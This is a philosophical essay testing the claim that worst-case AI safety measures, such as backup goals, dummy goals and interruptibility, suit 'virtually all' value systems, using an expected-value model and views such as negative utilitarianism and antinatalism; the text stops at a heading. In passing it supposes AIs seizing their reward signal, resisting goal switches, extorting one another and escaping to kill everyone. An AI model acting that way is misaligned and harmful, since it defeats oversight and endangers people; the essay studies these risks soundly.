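# Do worst-case AI safety measures really satisfy every value system?

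## Worst-case safety measures and the claim that everyone can accept them

Worst-case AI safety is technical research that aims to prevent the worst outcomes from advanced artificial intelligence, above all suffering on a vast scale. Most AI safety research instead aims for alignment, which means getting AI systems to pursue human values reliably. The researchers who proposed worst-case work tend to give special weight to preventing suffering, but they have also recommended such work to people who do not. In *Suffering-focused AI safety*, a report for the Foundational Research Institute (now the Center on Long-Term Risk), Lukas Gloor (2016) wrote that such measures are "positive or at worst 'unobjectionable'" for "virtually all other value systems".

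Here, a value system is a ranking of possible futures, together with how much better or worse each is than the others. It may come from a moral theory, a religion or one person's goals. If Gloor was right, people don't have to agree on what a good future looks like to support this kind of work, or at least not oppose it.

### How strong the claim is

Gloor makes the claim three times in eight pages, each time at a different strength. Gloor writes in the abstract that there is "a broad consensus among different moral views" that avoiding vast suffering is an ethical priority, and in the introduction that "people with many different value systems could get behind" the approach. The phrase "virtually all" appears only in the conclusion.

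The abstract and the conclusion also differ in subject: the abstract describes a consensus about an aim, while the conclusion is about "fail-safe" measures, which make an AI cause less suffering if its makers lose control of it. Someone can share the aim and still object to a particular measure because of the resources it takes or its other effects. However, a measure can be "unobjectionable" without having everyone's support, so a value system that is indifferent to the work counts in Gloor's favour.

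Kaj Sotala and Gloor (2017), in *Superintelligence as a Cause or Cure for Risks of Astronomical Suffering*, call preventing astronomical suffering "the common interest of many different value systems". They also write that "nearly all plausible value systems" will want to avoid it, though the word "plausible" lets a reader set aside any view that seems too strange. They grant that some interventions might make vast suffering less likely and extinction more likely, or the reverse, and that value systems would then take different sides. They therefore propose looking for interventions that reduce one risk without raising the other, or that reduce both. Only for these interventions do they say that "everyone" has an interest in pursuing them jointly, which leaves open how many exist. Simon Knutsson (2025), in *Ethical analysis of purported risks and disasters*, considers suffering and extinction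 side by side partly because measures against one risk may increase the other.

In *An introduction to worst-case AI safety*, Tobias Baumann uses the phrase "all value systems" about AI development in general. He expects that developing advanced AI in a careful, safety-conscious and cooperative way would probably improve the outcome for all of them, compared with a future that unchecked economic forces determine. For worst-case AI safety, he claims only that it and alignment are "complementary, not opposed", and that strong trade-offs between them are unlikely because engineers will design artificial agents from scratch. The Center on Long-Term Risk has used similarly broad language about making powerful AI systems more cooperative, which it calls "robustly valuable for everybody interested in shaping the long-run future", but that claim covers only people with that interest.

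So the claim to test is that "virtually all" value systems, in Gloor's phrase, can accept fail-safe measures. This is weaker than "every", which a single objecting value system would refute, and stronger than "many", which could be true despite a long list of objectors. Testing it requires a list of value systems to count, and Gloor did not supply one.

### Flourishing, extinction and vast suffering

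Discussions of the long-term future often focus on two outcomes, a flourishing civilisation and human extinction. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Reducing Risks of Astronomical Suffering* (2016), by David Althaus and Gloor, adds vast suffering as a third. It defines suffering risks, or s-risks, as risks of events that bring about suffering "in cosmically significant amounts". "Significant" here means relative to the future suffering we should expect anyway, counting only suffering that our actions can influence. Sotala and Gloor instead require severe suffering that vastly exceeds all the suffering that has existed on Earth so far. If the future will hold a great deal of suffering by default, the first standard is harder to meet.

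S-risks and existential risks overlap but are not the same. The philosopher Nick Bostrom defined an existential risk in 2002 as one that would annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential. Althaus and Gloor object that this definition groups an empty universe with a hellish one. Bostrom's definition also excludes some s-risks. For example, an event that added 10^25 unhappy beings to a future containing 10^35 happy ones would be an s-risk by Althaus and Gloor's definition, but not an existential risk, because the future would keep nearly all its potential.

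Extinction and vast suffering can also happen together. An AI that kills everyone might go on to fill space with suffering minds, or it might create nothing that suffers. Gloor's fail-safe measures aim largely to prevent that suffering. If humans lose control of AI, the hope is for an outcome that Gloor describes with the words "it could have been (much) worse". Baumann calls this a "benign" failure, in which humans may all die but no vast suffering follows.

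Sotala and Gloor suggest, by analogy with individual lives, that a civilisation might survive in conditions worse than extinction. They cite a survey of seriously ill hospital patients, most of whom rated being unable to leave bed, or depending on a feeding tube, as worse than death. The survey shows that people consider some lives worse than death, but it doesn't establish how many miserable lives would make a whole future worse than none. Value systems differ on that question.

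### Three routes to vast suffering

Gloor sorts the ways AI could lead to such outcomes by how much control its makers have.

In "controlled AI gone bad", the makers get the AI they wanted, but what they wanted causes harm. For example, they might instruct it to give every living human a planet or a galaxy, with no rules about what happens there, and some of the owners might enjoy hurting others.

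A "near miss" happens when an AI's makers try to do the right thing and almost succeed. They give the AI a goal that refers to sentient beings and to conditions meant to be good for them, but a programming mistake makes those conditions bad. The AI then fills as much of the universe as it can with miserable creatures.

An "uncontrolled AI" has goals that nobody intended and that probably have nothing to do with sentient beings, so any suffering it caused would be a by-product. For example, a superintelligent AI might simulate many runs of Darwinian evolution on planet-sized computers to estimate how common aliens are and what they are likely to value, in enough detail that the simulated animals feel pain. Gloor reasons that evolution produced many sentient minds, which is weak evidence that some of the easiest ways to build a mind also give it the capacity to suffer. An AI with no goal against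 suffering would accept it for the slightest benefit. Such an AI would also have reason to colonise space, because more resources make almost any goal easier to reach, so even a small share of its activity could cause an enormous amount of suffering.

This last route depends heavily on which computations can suffer, and Sotala and Gloor call that "a major question mark". If simple algorithms can suffer, an indifferent AI would create huge numbers of suffering computations more or less by accident. If suffering requires something like a particular kind of self-model, such an AI might rarely cause it.

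### The proposals of 2016

For cases where AI is controlled but the outcome is still bad, Gloor mostly suggested persuasion: raising concern for nonhuman and unfamiliar minds, promoting cooperation between people with different values, and funding whichever AI safety project has the best values. He did not count these suggestions as fail-safe measures, so they fall outside the claim that "virtually all" value systems can accept such measures. That seems right, because people have an obvious reason to object to a campaign to replace their values.

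The fail-safe measures are more technical, and three of them are concrete enough to describe.

An AI with backup goals would have goals in layers. If the top layer's implementation failed certain safety criteria, a simpler, less ambitious goal that is less likely to end badly would take over. *Focus areas of worst-case AI safety*, Baumann's list of research ideas, includes a version in which both layers are conditions within one overall goal, so that the AI would have no incentive to resist the switch. Gloor names two difficulties. The backup has to take over in the right circumstances, and people with different values have to agree on the safety criteria. The second is a problem for the claim that virtually all value systems can accept worst-case measures, because Gloor treats agreement among them as something still to be solved. Sotala and Gloor later warned that if the backup goal were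 to reduce suffering, rival AIs could create suffering, or threaten to, to extort concessions.

Researchers need to give experimental systems a goal to pursue during tests. Gloor proposed finding a "dummy goal" that is easy to program, is interesting enough to measure progress with, and would lead to a decent outcome if the system unexpectedly jumped to superintelligence. Baumann similarly suggested benign test environments, which includes keeping early systems from modelling other minds, since extortion and the simulation of sentient beings both depend on that ability.

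Gloor's argument for safety work on the designs that fail worst is based on opportunity costs. An AI whose goal is to make as many paperclips as possible has a reason to run few simulations, because it could make the matter they use into paperclips instead. An AI whose only goal is to protect one paperclip needs almost no resources for that, so it could use a galaxy's worth for research, defence and whatever else might help a little, and any of that might involve suffering. Gloor thought that AI systems trained purely by reward could end up like the second AI, because they might seize control of their own reward signal and then have few other goals. If so, safety research on such systems would do the most good. He added that this work should not speed up AI development, either in general or in the designs that are hard to control.

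### Fail-safe measures and worst-case AI safety

Gloor used "fail-safe" loosely, because work on controlling the most dangerous designs makes a failure less likely rather than milder.

Baumann distinguishes worst-case AI safety from fail-safe measures more carefully. He defines worst-case AI safety as any technical AI safety work that focuses on reducing s-risks. This covers AIs that would create suffering as a means to some other end, and conflicts in which one AI might threaten terrible things to extort another. It applies whether or not the AI is aligned with human values. A fail-safe measure, by contrast, improves the outcome if alignment fails.

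Neither worst-case AI safety nor ordinary AI safety contains the other. Engineers can give a perfectly aligned AI a surrogate goal, which is an extra goal that draws threats away from what people really care about. That counts as worst-case AI safety even though alignment hasn't failed. A fail-safe measure may also help ordinary AI safety, though Baumann thinks its use there is limited. If engineers block one harmful behaviour, a capable AI may switch to the most similar one they didn't block.

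Gloor said "virtually all" only of fail-safe measures. Extending the claim to everything now called worst-case AI safety requires a further argument.

### Reasons for the programme

Gloor thought that avoiding a few terrible outcomes should be easier than reaching one excellent one, because reaching utopia safely has more requirements. He argued that the right people must build the first superintelligence, know how to give it good values, describe those values properly, get its decision-making right, and guard against many unforeseen failures. Baumann agrees, but adds that the main obstacle might be getting any reliable guarantee about how an advanced AI will behave. In that case, a modest guarantee could be nearly as hard to get as an ambitious one. The backup goal has a smaller version of this problem, since a mechanism meant for when control fails must itself still work at that moment.

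Baumann also described the work as "about as neglected as it gets" and expected it to stay that way. He argued that companies have commercial reasons to want AI that does what they ask, but no similar reason to pay for precautions against s-risks.

Gloor asserts broad support for worst-case measures more than he argues for it, and the nearest thing to a defence is the survey of moral views in Sotala and Gloor's article. Classical utilitarianism, which treats happiness and suffering as equal and opposite, favours avoiding vast suffering but might permit it for the sake of even more happiness. Theories that add up other goods, such as satisfied preferences, reach similar conclusions. On rights-based theories, suffering is objectionable if people or animals have a right against it, or if the conditions that cause it violate some other right. Several other intuitions, such as that no amount of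 happiness can make up for torture, give s-risks even higher priority. In a footnote, though, Sotala and Gloor say they will not survey the intuitions that point the other way, because they only want to show that many people would consider s-risks important to avoid. The survey does show that many would, but not that "virtually all" would, because it leaves out the views most likely to object.

Anthony DiGiovanni makes a more careful version of the claim in *Beginner's guide to reducing s-risks*. He suggests that people who are unsure which moral view is right may do best to choose what a wide range of views rates as good, even if few rank it first. He argues that most views agree severe suffering is worth preventing but disagree about what is positively valuable. He also reports a rival argument from the same uncertainty, that we should make sure humanity survives so that it has time to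 work out what matters. The agreement that s-risks are bad is again agreement about an aim.

### Gloor's later verdict and the Center's work in 2026

Gloor himself lost confidence in most of the 2016 proposals. In a comment under Baumann's introduction, he called most of the ideas in his report "inapplicable and way too 'clumsy'" compared with the most promising approaches to alignment. He disliked many of the ideas in Baumann's list for similar reasons. He tentatively preferred research on bargaining, threats and the decision theory behind them, "things like surrogate goals", and ways to carry out pivotal acts safely without first specifying human values in full. A pivotal act is a decisive use of AI that puts the world in a much safer position.

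This judgement was about whether the measures would work, and Gloor did not withdraw the claim that people with other value systems could accept them. But it means little that people could accept a measure nobody can build. The claim matters more for the work that replaced these measures.

The Center on Long-Term Risk has moved in much the same direction. Its *Research* page lists two agendas that cover most of its current work. One is experimental and studies "personas", bundles of correlated traits in language models. The Center's researchers helped show that training a model on the narrow task of writing insecure code can make it give malicious advice on unrelated subjects. According to the Center's *Summer Update 2026* (2026), the team has recently narrowed its focus to malevolent personas. The other agenda concerns safe Pareto improvements, which DiGiovanni, in *Safe Pareto Improvements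 Research Agenda*, describes as changes to how agents bargain that make all of them better off, whatever their original strategies. Surrogate goals are one example, and in another, AIs that fail to reach a deal honour the result of a simulated war instead of fighting a real one. The Center is building tests of whether current models endorse commitments that would rule out such arrangements, but it says very limited capacity is holding the work back.

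Some of the 2016 thinking survives in this work. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Model Persona Research Agenda* states a preference that misaligned AIs be indifferent to people rather than actively malicious, which is Gloor's benign failure in newer terms. However, the main worry has changed from suffering as a by-product to suffering created on purpose. Safe Pareto improvements also carry a guarantee much like Gloor's, since they leave "all parties" better off. But the parties are only those doing the bargaining, so a bystander whose values none of them shares could still be left worse off.

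## What it takes for a measure to be acceptable to a value system

Accepting a safety measure can mean only not voting against it, or it can mean funding it before anything else. Gloor's claim about "virtually all" value systems is much easier to defend in the weaker sense.

### Four strengths of acceptance

Suppose a foundation wants the future to hold a large and happy civilisation, and someone asks it to fund research on backup goals for AI. The trustees might judge the research harmless, meaning that by their values it doesn't make the future worse. They might judge it beneficial, meaning that it makes the future at least slightly better. They might judge it worth its cost, meaning that funding it is better than leaving the money unspent. Or they might judge it the best use of their next grant. Each judgement implies the weaker ones, but a trustee who thinks the research is only harmless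 has no reason yet to pay for it.

Published claims vary between these strengths, and so do Gloor's three wordings. "Unobjectionable" means harmless, "could get behind" sounds at least beneficial, and "ethical priority" sounds close to the best use of effort. Sotala and Gloor write that any value system that puts weight on preventing suffering has "at least some interest" in preventing s-risks, which amounts to saying that success would be beneficial. Elsewhere in the article, they call making such outcomes less likely "a high priority". DiGiovanni makes the strongest claim but words it more cautiously, suggesting that reducing s-risks "could be a candidate for a top priority" for altruists who want to influence the long-term future.

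Sotala and Gloor say that a bad outcome is worth working on only if it is severe enough, it is reasonably probable, and there is some way to make it less likely or less severe. A value system determines only the severity, so two people with identical values can disagree about whether a measure is worth taking if one of them thinks it won't work.

Baumann distinguishes more consistently between stronger and weaker kinds of acceptability. He doesn't expect every value system to consider worst-case work the best use of its effort. In *An introduction to worst-case AI safety*, he calls the choice between alignment and worst-case work "mainly a normative question" and expects views that put great value on utopia to favour alignment. He adds in a footnote that a view with a very specific idea of utopia might do better to pursue its own project than ordinary alignment.

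A measure can be harmless by a value system's standards and still be far from worth its cost. The US government uses a figure of about $10 million per life to estimate what Americans would pay to reduce their risk of death. In Tremlett's *Existential Choices Symposium with Will MacAskill and other special guests* (2025), a written online discussion, the philosopher Will MacAskill said that, on that figure, the country would pay over $1 trillion to avoid a 0.1-percentage-point risk of a catastrophe that killed everyone in it. By contrast, he said that even the latent interest in getting a somewhat better future out of a misaligned AI that kills us all is "tiny". That goal is very close to the purpose of a fail-safe measure.

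Tremlett and another participant objected to the dollar figure because officials use it for small trade-offs and it may mean little when applied to extinction. Their objection seems right, but the contrast doesn't depend on the figure. Most people have strong reasons to want to stay alive, but few have thought about what an AI might do after killing them. They might find fail-safe research harmless and still give it no money. MacAskill concluded, more encouragingly for the research, that if society won't take up such work, the few people who care about it can make more difference.

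### Whether a view permits the means

These four judgements are all about results. Some value systems also include duties or rights, which can rule out a measure even if its results are good by the system's own standards. Philosophers sometimes describe this as the difference between promoting a value and honouring it. Someone who promotes honesty tries to bring about as much of it as possible, while someone who honours it doesn't lie, even when one lie would prevent ten others.

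For example, researchers might test a safeguard against extortion by having one AI threaten simulated minds that might be able to suffer. Even if testing prevented far more suffering than it caused, a value system that gives sentient beings a right not to be treated this way would forbid the test, though it might strongly favour the safeguard.

Pivotal acts, which Gloor later listed among the more promising directions, raise a different problem. A small group would use AI to decide something for everyone, and people could object to that even if they liked the decision. In Tremlett's symposium, the grantmaker Tyler John described attempts to change the long-run course of civilisation as "longterm power grabs" by people with particular values. John called this view cynical and oversimplified, but said it was roughly what he believed. The same view applies to worst-case safety if the people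 doing the work intend to impose its results on others.

Most of the 2016 measures look easier to permit. Giving a test system a harmless goal, for example, doesn't break a promise or violate anyone's rights. A view that consists mainly of duties to family, neighbours or God may contain nothing else that bears on such a measure, and that is enough to make the measure "unobjectionable" under that view.

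### A model with three outcomes

A small model shows how much agreement is possible among value systems that evaluate measures by their results. Suppose the future has three possible outcomes: flourishing (U), extinction without vast suffering (E), and vast suffering, whether or not humans survive (S). The same letters also stand for the value that a given value system assigns to each outcome.

A measure changes the probabilities of these outcomes. Call the changes dU, dE and dS. They add up to zero, because the three probabilities must still add up to one. The measure then changes the expected value of the future by

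dU × U + dE × E + dS × S

and a value system accepts the measure if this sum is not negative. That is the harmless standard. If the sum is positive, the measure is beneficial, and to be worth its cost it must also exceed whatever the value system gives up by spending the resources. Only the gaps between outcomes matter, since adding the same number to U, E and S leaves the sum unchanged.

The changes also depend on what would happen otherwise. Baumann's remark about careful AI development and "all value systems", for instance, compared such development with unchecked economic forces. By some value systems' standards, careful development might still be worse than never building advanced AI.

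No measure can please every conceivable value system. Take any measure that changes the probabilities, and imagine a value system whose values are the changes with their signs reversed, so that U = −dU, E = −dE and S = −dS. For that system, the change in expected value is

−(dU² + dE² + dS²)

which is always negative, because at least one of the changes is not zero. The system therefore rejects the measure. If the measure moves 0.1 percentage points of probability from S to E, for instance, the system that rejects it ranks vast suffering first, flourishing second and extinction last.

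Gloor's "virtually all" allows for one strange value system that objects. However, every value system has a mirror image, which assigns the same values with opposite signs. Whenever a measure benefits one member of the pair, it harms the other by the same amount. So if we count conceivable value systems in any way that treats mirror images equally, the systems that gain from a measure never outnumber those that lose. "Virtually all" can be true only if we have some reason to count one member of a pair and leave out the other.

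The opposite mistake is to set the standard so low that everything passes. In the Future of Life Institute podcast episode *Astronomical Future Suffering and Superintelligence with Kaj Sotala* (2018), Sotala hoped that people with different ethics would work together on interventions that are "a net positive in at least one person's value system". If that person could have any values, every measure that changes the probabilities would pass, because a value system with U = dU, E = dE and S = dS always gains from it. Sotala presumably meant interventions that are positive for someone and negative for nobody, which is a much stricter test.

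A more useful result holds for a smaller set of value systems. If a measure only moves probability out of S, every value system that ranks S last accepts it. Suppose the measure moves an amount a from S to U and an amount b from S to E, where neither amount is negative. The change in expected value is

a(U − S) + b(E − S)

If S is the worst outcome, neither bracket can be negative, so the sum can't be either. The value systems only have to agree that S is worst. One may value flourishing most while another prefers extinction, and they may disagree enormously about how much worse S is than the other outcomes.

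This is probably the best argument for Gloor's claim, and it fits benign failures well. If an AI would kill everyone with or without a safeguard, and the safeguard only stops it from creating suffering minds afterwards, then the safeguard's sole effect is to change the outcome from S to E.

But the condition on the measure can't be loosened. If the measure reduces the probability of U even slightly, a system that values almost only flourishing, with U = 1, E = 0 and S slightly below zero, will reject it. If it reduces the probability of E, a system that values almost only extinction will reject it. The second case is a problem for Sotala and Gloor's claim that "everyone" has an interest in interventions that avoid trading one risk for the other. An intervention that reduces only the risk of extinction moves probability from E to U, which is worse for anyone who ranks extinction above flourishing.

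Whether a value system ranks S last also depends on what S contains. Sotala and Gloor use a simplified calculus in which a mostly happy life counts as +1, a mostly unhappy one as −1 and a life that never happens as 0. They distinguish futures in which unhappy lives outnumber happy ones over all of history from futures in which only a fraction of the population suffers terribly, though still enough to count as an s-risk.

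In the Future of Life Institute podcast, Sotala gave an example of the latter, with one galaxy of people in terrible pain and 500 galaxies of happy people. If the galaxies are equally populous, the calculus scores this future at 499 galaxies' worth of happy lives and extinction at zero. A classical utilitarian who used it would welcome a measure that rescued the suffering galaxy but reject one that prevented the whole future. Sotala said that "probably all value systems" would find the outcome very much worth avoiding. This is true of the suffering, but the utilitarian would not want to avoid the future as a whole. The proof covers classical utilitarians only if S is limited to futures with more misery than happiness overall.

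Three outcomes are too few. Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026) argues against "maxipok", Bostrom's rule of maximising the probability of avoiding existential catastrophe, partly because likely futures are not all either extremely good or nearly worthless. One reason to expect outcomes in between, given in Forethought's *Against Maxipok*, is that different nations, ideologies or star systems will probably divide up the future's resources, and some could flourish while others are miserable.

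Adding outcomes doesn't affect the proof that every measure has a conceivable objector, or the argument from mirror images. The more general positive result is that a value system accepts any measure that only moves probability from one outcome to another it ranks at least as high. This also covers measures that make vast suffering milder, if we count the milder version as a separate outcome. But with hundreds of mixed futures to compare, value systems can disagree in many more ways about which moves are improvements. The model also assumes we know how a measure changes the probabilities, which we rarely do in practice.

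### A measure with a side effect

Now suppose that a measure moves an amount s of probability from S to E, but also moves an amount e from U to E. A backup goal might do this. It might take over from an AI that was about to create vast suffering, but it might also take over by mistake from an AI that would have built a good future, and leave nobody alive. A value system accepts the measure if

s(E − S) ≥ e(U − E)

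With s at 0.1 percentage points and e at 0.5, the gap between extinction and vast suffering must be at least five times the gap between flourishing and extinction. The table below shows whether the measure is acceptable to each of three value systems, based on changes in percentage points multiplied by value. Each system has its own scale, so only the signs can be compared between rows.

| Value system | U | E | S | Change without the side effect | Change with the side effect | Verdict with the side effect |
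|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Symmetric | 1 | 0 | −1 | +0.1 | −0.4 | Rejects |
| Weights suffering 100 times | 1 | 0 | −100 | +10 | +9.5 | Accepts |
| Ranks extinction above flourishing | −1 | 0 | −10 | +1 | +1.5 | Accepts |

All three systems accept the measure without the side effect, as the proof guarantees, but the symmetric system rejects it once the side effect is included. The system that gives suffering 100 times the weight counts the side effect as a small loss, and would still accept the measure with a loss of up to 10 percentage points of flourishing. The system that ranks extinction above flourishing rates the measure higher with the side effect than without it. These last two systems both accept the measure, but they disagree on whether to spend money removing the side effect.

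The symmetric system's verdict depends on its principles and on how many lives each future holds. If the miserable future held five times as many lives as the happy one, S would be −5, and the gain would equal the loss.

Some people might also accept the measure even if they don't think they give suffering extra weight. In Tremlett's symposium, MacAskill imagined a "Common-sense Eutopia", in which a large, free and very happy civilisation stays within the solar system for about five billion years. Civilisation could perhaps reach around 10^22 stars, so if value grows in proportion to the number of happy people, this future achieves almost none of the possible value. MacAskill found that conclusion very hard to believe, though he thought the alternatives had serious problems too. Someone who shares his intuition puts something like a ceiling on the value of U. If they put no similar ceiling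 on how bad suffering can get, the gap between E and S could easily be more than five times the gap between U and E.

### Which value systems should count

If all conceivable value systems count, Gloor's claim is false for every measure, as the mirror-image value systems show. But many conceivable value systems have no adherents, and it would be odd to reject a safety measure because of them.

If we count the value systems that people actually hold, the claim becomes empirical, and its truth may depend on how we count. If 99% of people accept a measure but twenty small sects object, "virtually all" could be true of people and false of value systems. The survey of moral views by Sotala and Gloor doesn't settle the matter, because it covers theories that philosophers have proposed, and most people have never worked out how much worse one cosmic future is than another. Their statement that "no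 one intrinsically wants things to go badly", made while setting out the case for optimism about the future, doesn't rule out people who want others to suffer, since such people wouldn't regard getting their wish as things going badly. The article later describes such people.

A third option is to count only the value systems that people would still hold if they had the facts right and had heard the best arguments. This removes views that rest on mistakes, but nobody knows which views would remain. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Will morally motivated actors steer us towards a near-best future?*, ask how far future decision-makers will converge on accurate moral views, and how much compromise could achieve if they don't. If everyone converged on one view, calling a measure acceptable to "virtually all value systems" would mean only that it was acceptable to that view. If they didn't,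 some value systems that object to the measure might remain. On the Future of Life Institute podcast, Sotala doubted that anyone could resolve ethics to everyone's satisfaction, because many disagreements may stem from intuitions that people get from their genes or upbringing.

Any restriction on which value systems count can make the claim true by definition. For example, value systems that put weight on preventing suffering have, almost by definition, some interest in preventing vast suffering. The word "plausible" has the same effect if a defender uses it to dismiss every objector, because no evidence could then count against the claim.

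Political philosophers debate a similar problem under the name of public reason, the idea that rules must be justifiable to everyone subject to them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Public Reason* places this idea between two simpler standards, consent and truth. It would add nothing to those standards if "acceptable to all" meant only that people already consent, or only that the rule is correct. Gloor's claim is closer to the consent standard if it counts the views people hold now, and closer to the truth standard if it counts the views that survive reflection.

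The choice of group matters just as much in politics. No law will pass if the group includes committed anarchists, who reject all state coercion, but nearly any law based on the right principles will pass if the group includes only people who already share them. Political liberalism narrows the group by giving full standing only to people who are "reasonable" in a demanding sense. Besch (2013), in *On Political Legitimacy, Reasonableness, and Perfectionism*, argues that this makes it dogmatic and exclusivist in debates about theories of justice.

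Estlund (1998), in *The Insularity of the Reasonable*, shows how a principle that gives one group the say over which premises are allowed can fail its own test. If political arguments could use only premises acceptable to all redheads, that principle would itself be a premise in political argument, so all redheads would have to accept it. Many wouldn't, for the same reasons as everyone else. Estlund concludes that the members of the chosen group must accept that only their agreement counts.

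Suppose someone likewise said that a safety measure is justified whenever every value system that ranks vast suffering last accepts it. Many people who rank it last would reject that rule, because they think people who rank something else last should still have a say. Gloor never proposed such a rule, and Estlund's argument doesn't apply to his claim about who would object. It is an objection to anyone who excludes the objectors and then treats the lack of objections as permission to go ahead.

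A fairer procedure is to settle the list of value systems before looking at their verdicts, using criteria unrelated to suffering, such as how many people hold a view and whether it depends on factual errors. A religion with millions of followers who believe in eternal punishment would then stay on the list, and its defenders and critics could check whether it really objects to a measure such as giving a test system a harmless goal.

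## Views that welcome human extinction

Some people would welcome human extinction, so we might expect them to judge worst-case measures differently from everyone else. They disagree about why extinction would be good and how it should come about, though critics often lump them together. Negative utilitarians want to minimise suffering. Antinatalists think it is wrong to create new people. The voluntary extinction movement wants humans to stop having children, mainly for the sake of the rest of nature. Others would be happy for humans to give way to AI systems that lead better lives than ours. Whether these groups can accept a safety measure depends largely on what an AI would do once humans were gone.

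### Negative utilitarianism and the world-exploder

Strict negative utilitarianism is the view that we should minimise suffering and give no weight to happiness. Karl Popper suggested that utilitarians should aim for "the least amount of avoidable suffering for all" instead of the greatest happiness. R. N. Smart replied with an example in *Negative Utilitarianism* (1958). Suppose a ruler has a weapon that can destroy the human race instantly and painlessly. Everyone now alive would otherwise suffer at least a little before dying naturally, so using the weapon is bound to reduce suffering, and under negative utilitarianism the ruler has a duty to use it. Smart thought we would "assuredly regard such an action as wicked".

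Popper also held two principles that Smart shortened to "Tolerate the tolerant" and "No tyranny". Someone who blew up the world might break both. Smart answered that these principles matter because of what happens when people ignore them. Tyranny, for example, leads to misery in the long run, but there is no long run after the world has ended. If Popper kept the principles anyway, they would conflict with the aim of reducing suffering, and Smart thought anyone who took that aim seriously would have to override them. Smart granted that a negative principle has some advantages in politics, because "people more readily agree on evils than on goods". Gloor's claim about worst-case measures relies on much the same idea.

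Knutsson (2019), in *The world destruction argument*, accepts that negative utilitarianism has this implication but denies that it's a reason to prefer traditional, or classical, utilitarianism. Suppose someone could kill everyone on Earth and replace them with beings whose lives would contain slightly more happiness overall. Traditional utilitarianism implies that this would be right, even if the victims lived in a paradise without suffering. Knutsson finds that harder to accept than Smart's case. We sometimes excuse killing that prevents something worse, such as putting down a badly injured animal or shooting an attacker, but creating extra happiness doesn't seem to justify killing anyone.

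This is a good reply to other utilitarians. It is a weaker reply to people who think killing everyone is wrong because it violates the victims' rights, since they can reject both theories.

### Antinatalism and voluntary extinction

Benatar, in *Better Never to Have Been* (2006), argues that coming into existence is always a serious harm, for animals as well as humans. As the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Anti-Natalism* explains, his main argument starts from the claim that the absence of pain is good even if nobody exists to enjoy it, but the absence of pleasure is bad only if it deprives somebody. People who never exist therefore miss nothing, while everyone who does exist suffers some harm.

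Critics reject the asymmetry in several ways. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Metz suggests that when nobody exists, the absence of pain is merely not bad and the absence of pleasure merely not good, which makes pain and pleasure symmetrical. Harman objects that if nobody exists, the absence of pain may be good in some impersonal sense but isn't good for anyone.

Benatar thinks it would be better if humans became extinct, and better sooner than later, other things being equal. Even if he is right, it doesn't follow that anyone should kill. He holds that no life is worth starting, but that many lives are worth continuing once started. He also distinguishes "killing-extinction", which cuts lives short, from "dying-extinction", in which people live out their lives and nobody replaces them. He thinks a programme of killing would face moral problems that dying out would not.

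Benatar also worries about the last people, because they would grow old with few younger people to support them. He therefore considers a phased extinction, in which births continue for a while below the replacement rate. Creating these people might be justified if it reduced the total harm, though a strict view of rights would forbid harming them for other people's benefit.

Philosophers disagree about whether we ought to choose extinction if it would be better. Roberts (2025), in *Can We Explain the Extinction Intuition*, assumes for the sake of argument that what we ought to do closely tracks which outcome is better. On that assumption, an antinatalist must say that choosing extinction is obligatory and choosing survival is wrong, even if the future people would have been happy and would have made nobody else worse off. Sullivan-Bissett, in *Better to Return Whence We Came*, discusses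 pro-mortalism, roughly the view that we would be better off dead, and rejects the assumption, holding that something can be best for us without morality or rationality requiring us to bring it about. Benatar's position needs a similar distinction between what is best and what we are required to do, or else a separate objection to killing.

Mogensen observes in *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival* that people who worry about our effects on animals and the natural world are especially likely to doubt that extinction would be bad. The Voluntary Human Extinction Movement, for example, asks people to stop having children, under the motto "May we live long and die out". It doesn't endorse any method that would cause suffering or shorten lives. A fringe group called the Gaia Liberation Front has called for killing everyone, but most people who favour extinction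 reject that.

### An AI that kills everyone and then creates no suffering

Suppose a laboratory gives its test systems a dummy goal, as Gloor proposed in 2016, and one of them escapes and kills everyone, as it would have with any other goal. The dummy goal's only effect is to prevent the AI from creating suffering minds afterwards.

Negative utilitarians have very strong reason to support worst-case AI safety measures. Their priority is to reduce suffering, so they care greatly whether the universe ends up empty or full of suffering.

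Benatar would condemn the killing, but it happens with or without the dummy goal. He would also have a reason to favour the measure, because on his theory the AI spares minds harm by not creating them. He would prefer a dummy goal that led to no minds at all over one that only prevented vast suffering, because he would think it better not to create even mostly contented minds that suffered now and then.

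An environmentalist who favours voluntary human extinction might not consider such an outcome benign, because an AI could turn every forest and ocean into machinery without creating any new suffering, destroying what the movement hoped to save. But if the AI would have destroyed nature anyway, the dummy goal makes this no worse. The environmentalist could see little point in the measure and still find it harmless, which counts in Gloor's favour.

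A benign failure may also leave much suffering in place. Knutsson points out that if only humans died, there would be more room for suffering wild animals and no humans who might one day help them. Even if all sentient life on Earth died, creatures that suffer could evolve again. Humans who survived might also eventually reduce suffering elsewhere in the universe.

These possibilities matter most to people who want to end all suffering, not just avoid more of it. The nineteenth-century philosopher Eduard von Hartmann argued that humanity should keep developing science and technology until it could end all life everywhere. An AI that killed everyone on Earth and then did nothing would prevent humanity from carrying out that plan.

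Someone like Hartmann could reasonably object to a backup goal if it might take over from an AI that was about to carry out his project. He could also object to spending money on benign failures when it could go towards ending all suffering. But he would have no complaint about a measure that took nothing away from his project and only replaced vast suffering with an empty universe. In 2018, Gloor also gave the apparent emptiness of the observable universe as a reason to worry less about suffering elsewhere.

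### Measures that keep humans alive

Some worst-case measures also make human survival more likely. Gloor, for example, suggested research on interruptibility, designing AI systems so that people can safely stop them. If this research works, it may prevent vast suffering and save humanity.

Suppose an escaped AI has a 10% chance of creating suffering across whole galaxies, and otherwise kills everyone and creates nothing. If people stop it, they survive, but their descendants might create just as much suffering. The survivors' ordinary suffering is small enough by comparison to ignore. A negative utilitarian should want people to stop the AI if the risk from their descendants is 3%, but should want the AI to go ahead if that risk is 20%.

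A negative utilitarian who objects to interruptibility has to believe that surviving humans are more dangerous than the AI. Many may not believe this. Knutsson notes that extinction caused by AI is more likely than other kinds to replace humans with a far larger number of sentient beings beyond Earth.

An antinatalist has an additional reason to support interruptibility, because an AI that kills everyone cuts short lives that may be worth continuing. The voluntary extinction movement does too, because it wants people to choose not to have children, which they can't do if an AI kills them.

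### Successors who might be happy

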